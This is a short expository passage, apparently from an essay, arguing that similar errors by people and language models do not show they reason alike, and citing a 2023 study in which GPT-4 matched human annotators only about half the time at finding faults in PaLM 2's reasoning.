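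This doesn't mean that people and models reason the same way. Two students can write the same wrong answer because they made the same slip, or because one copied from the other. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and in that text a stove usually makes food hot. A model could pick up this expectation without having anything like a person's understanding of cooking. Similar errors also don't establish that people reflect by pattern matching alone, since people may use abstract models when they step back and check. The critic's assumption about people could still be true, but it needs separate evidence.

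None of these studies gave people and models the same faulty reasoning and compared how often each found the fault. Tyen and colleagues came closer in 2023, when they had GPT-4 and human annotators check PaLM 2's reasoning. The annotators were nearly unanimous, but GPT-4's judgements matched theirs only about half the time. The comparison favours people because the annotators' judgements were the answer key, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the gap is large enough to show that a model can be much worse than people at finding mistakes, even if models and people often make the same ones.
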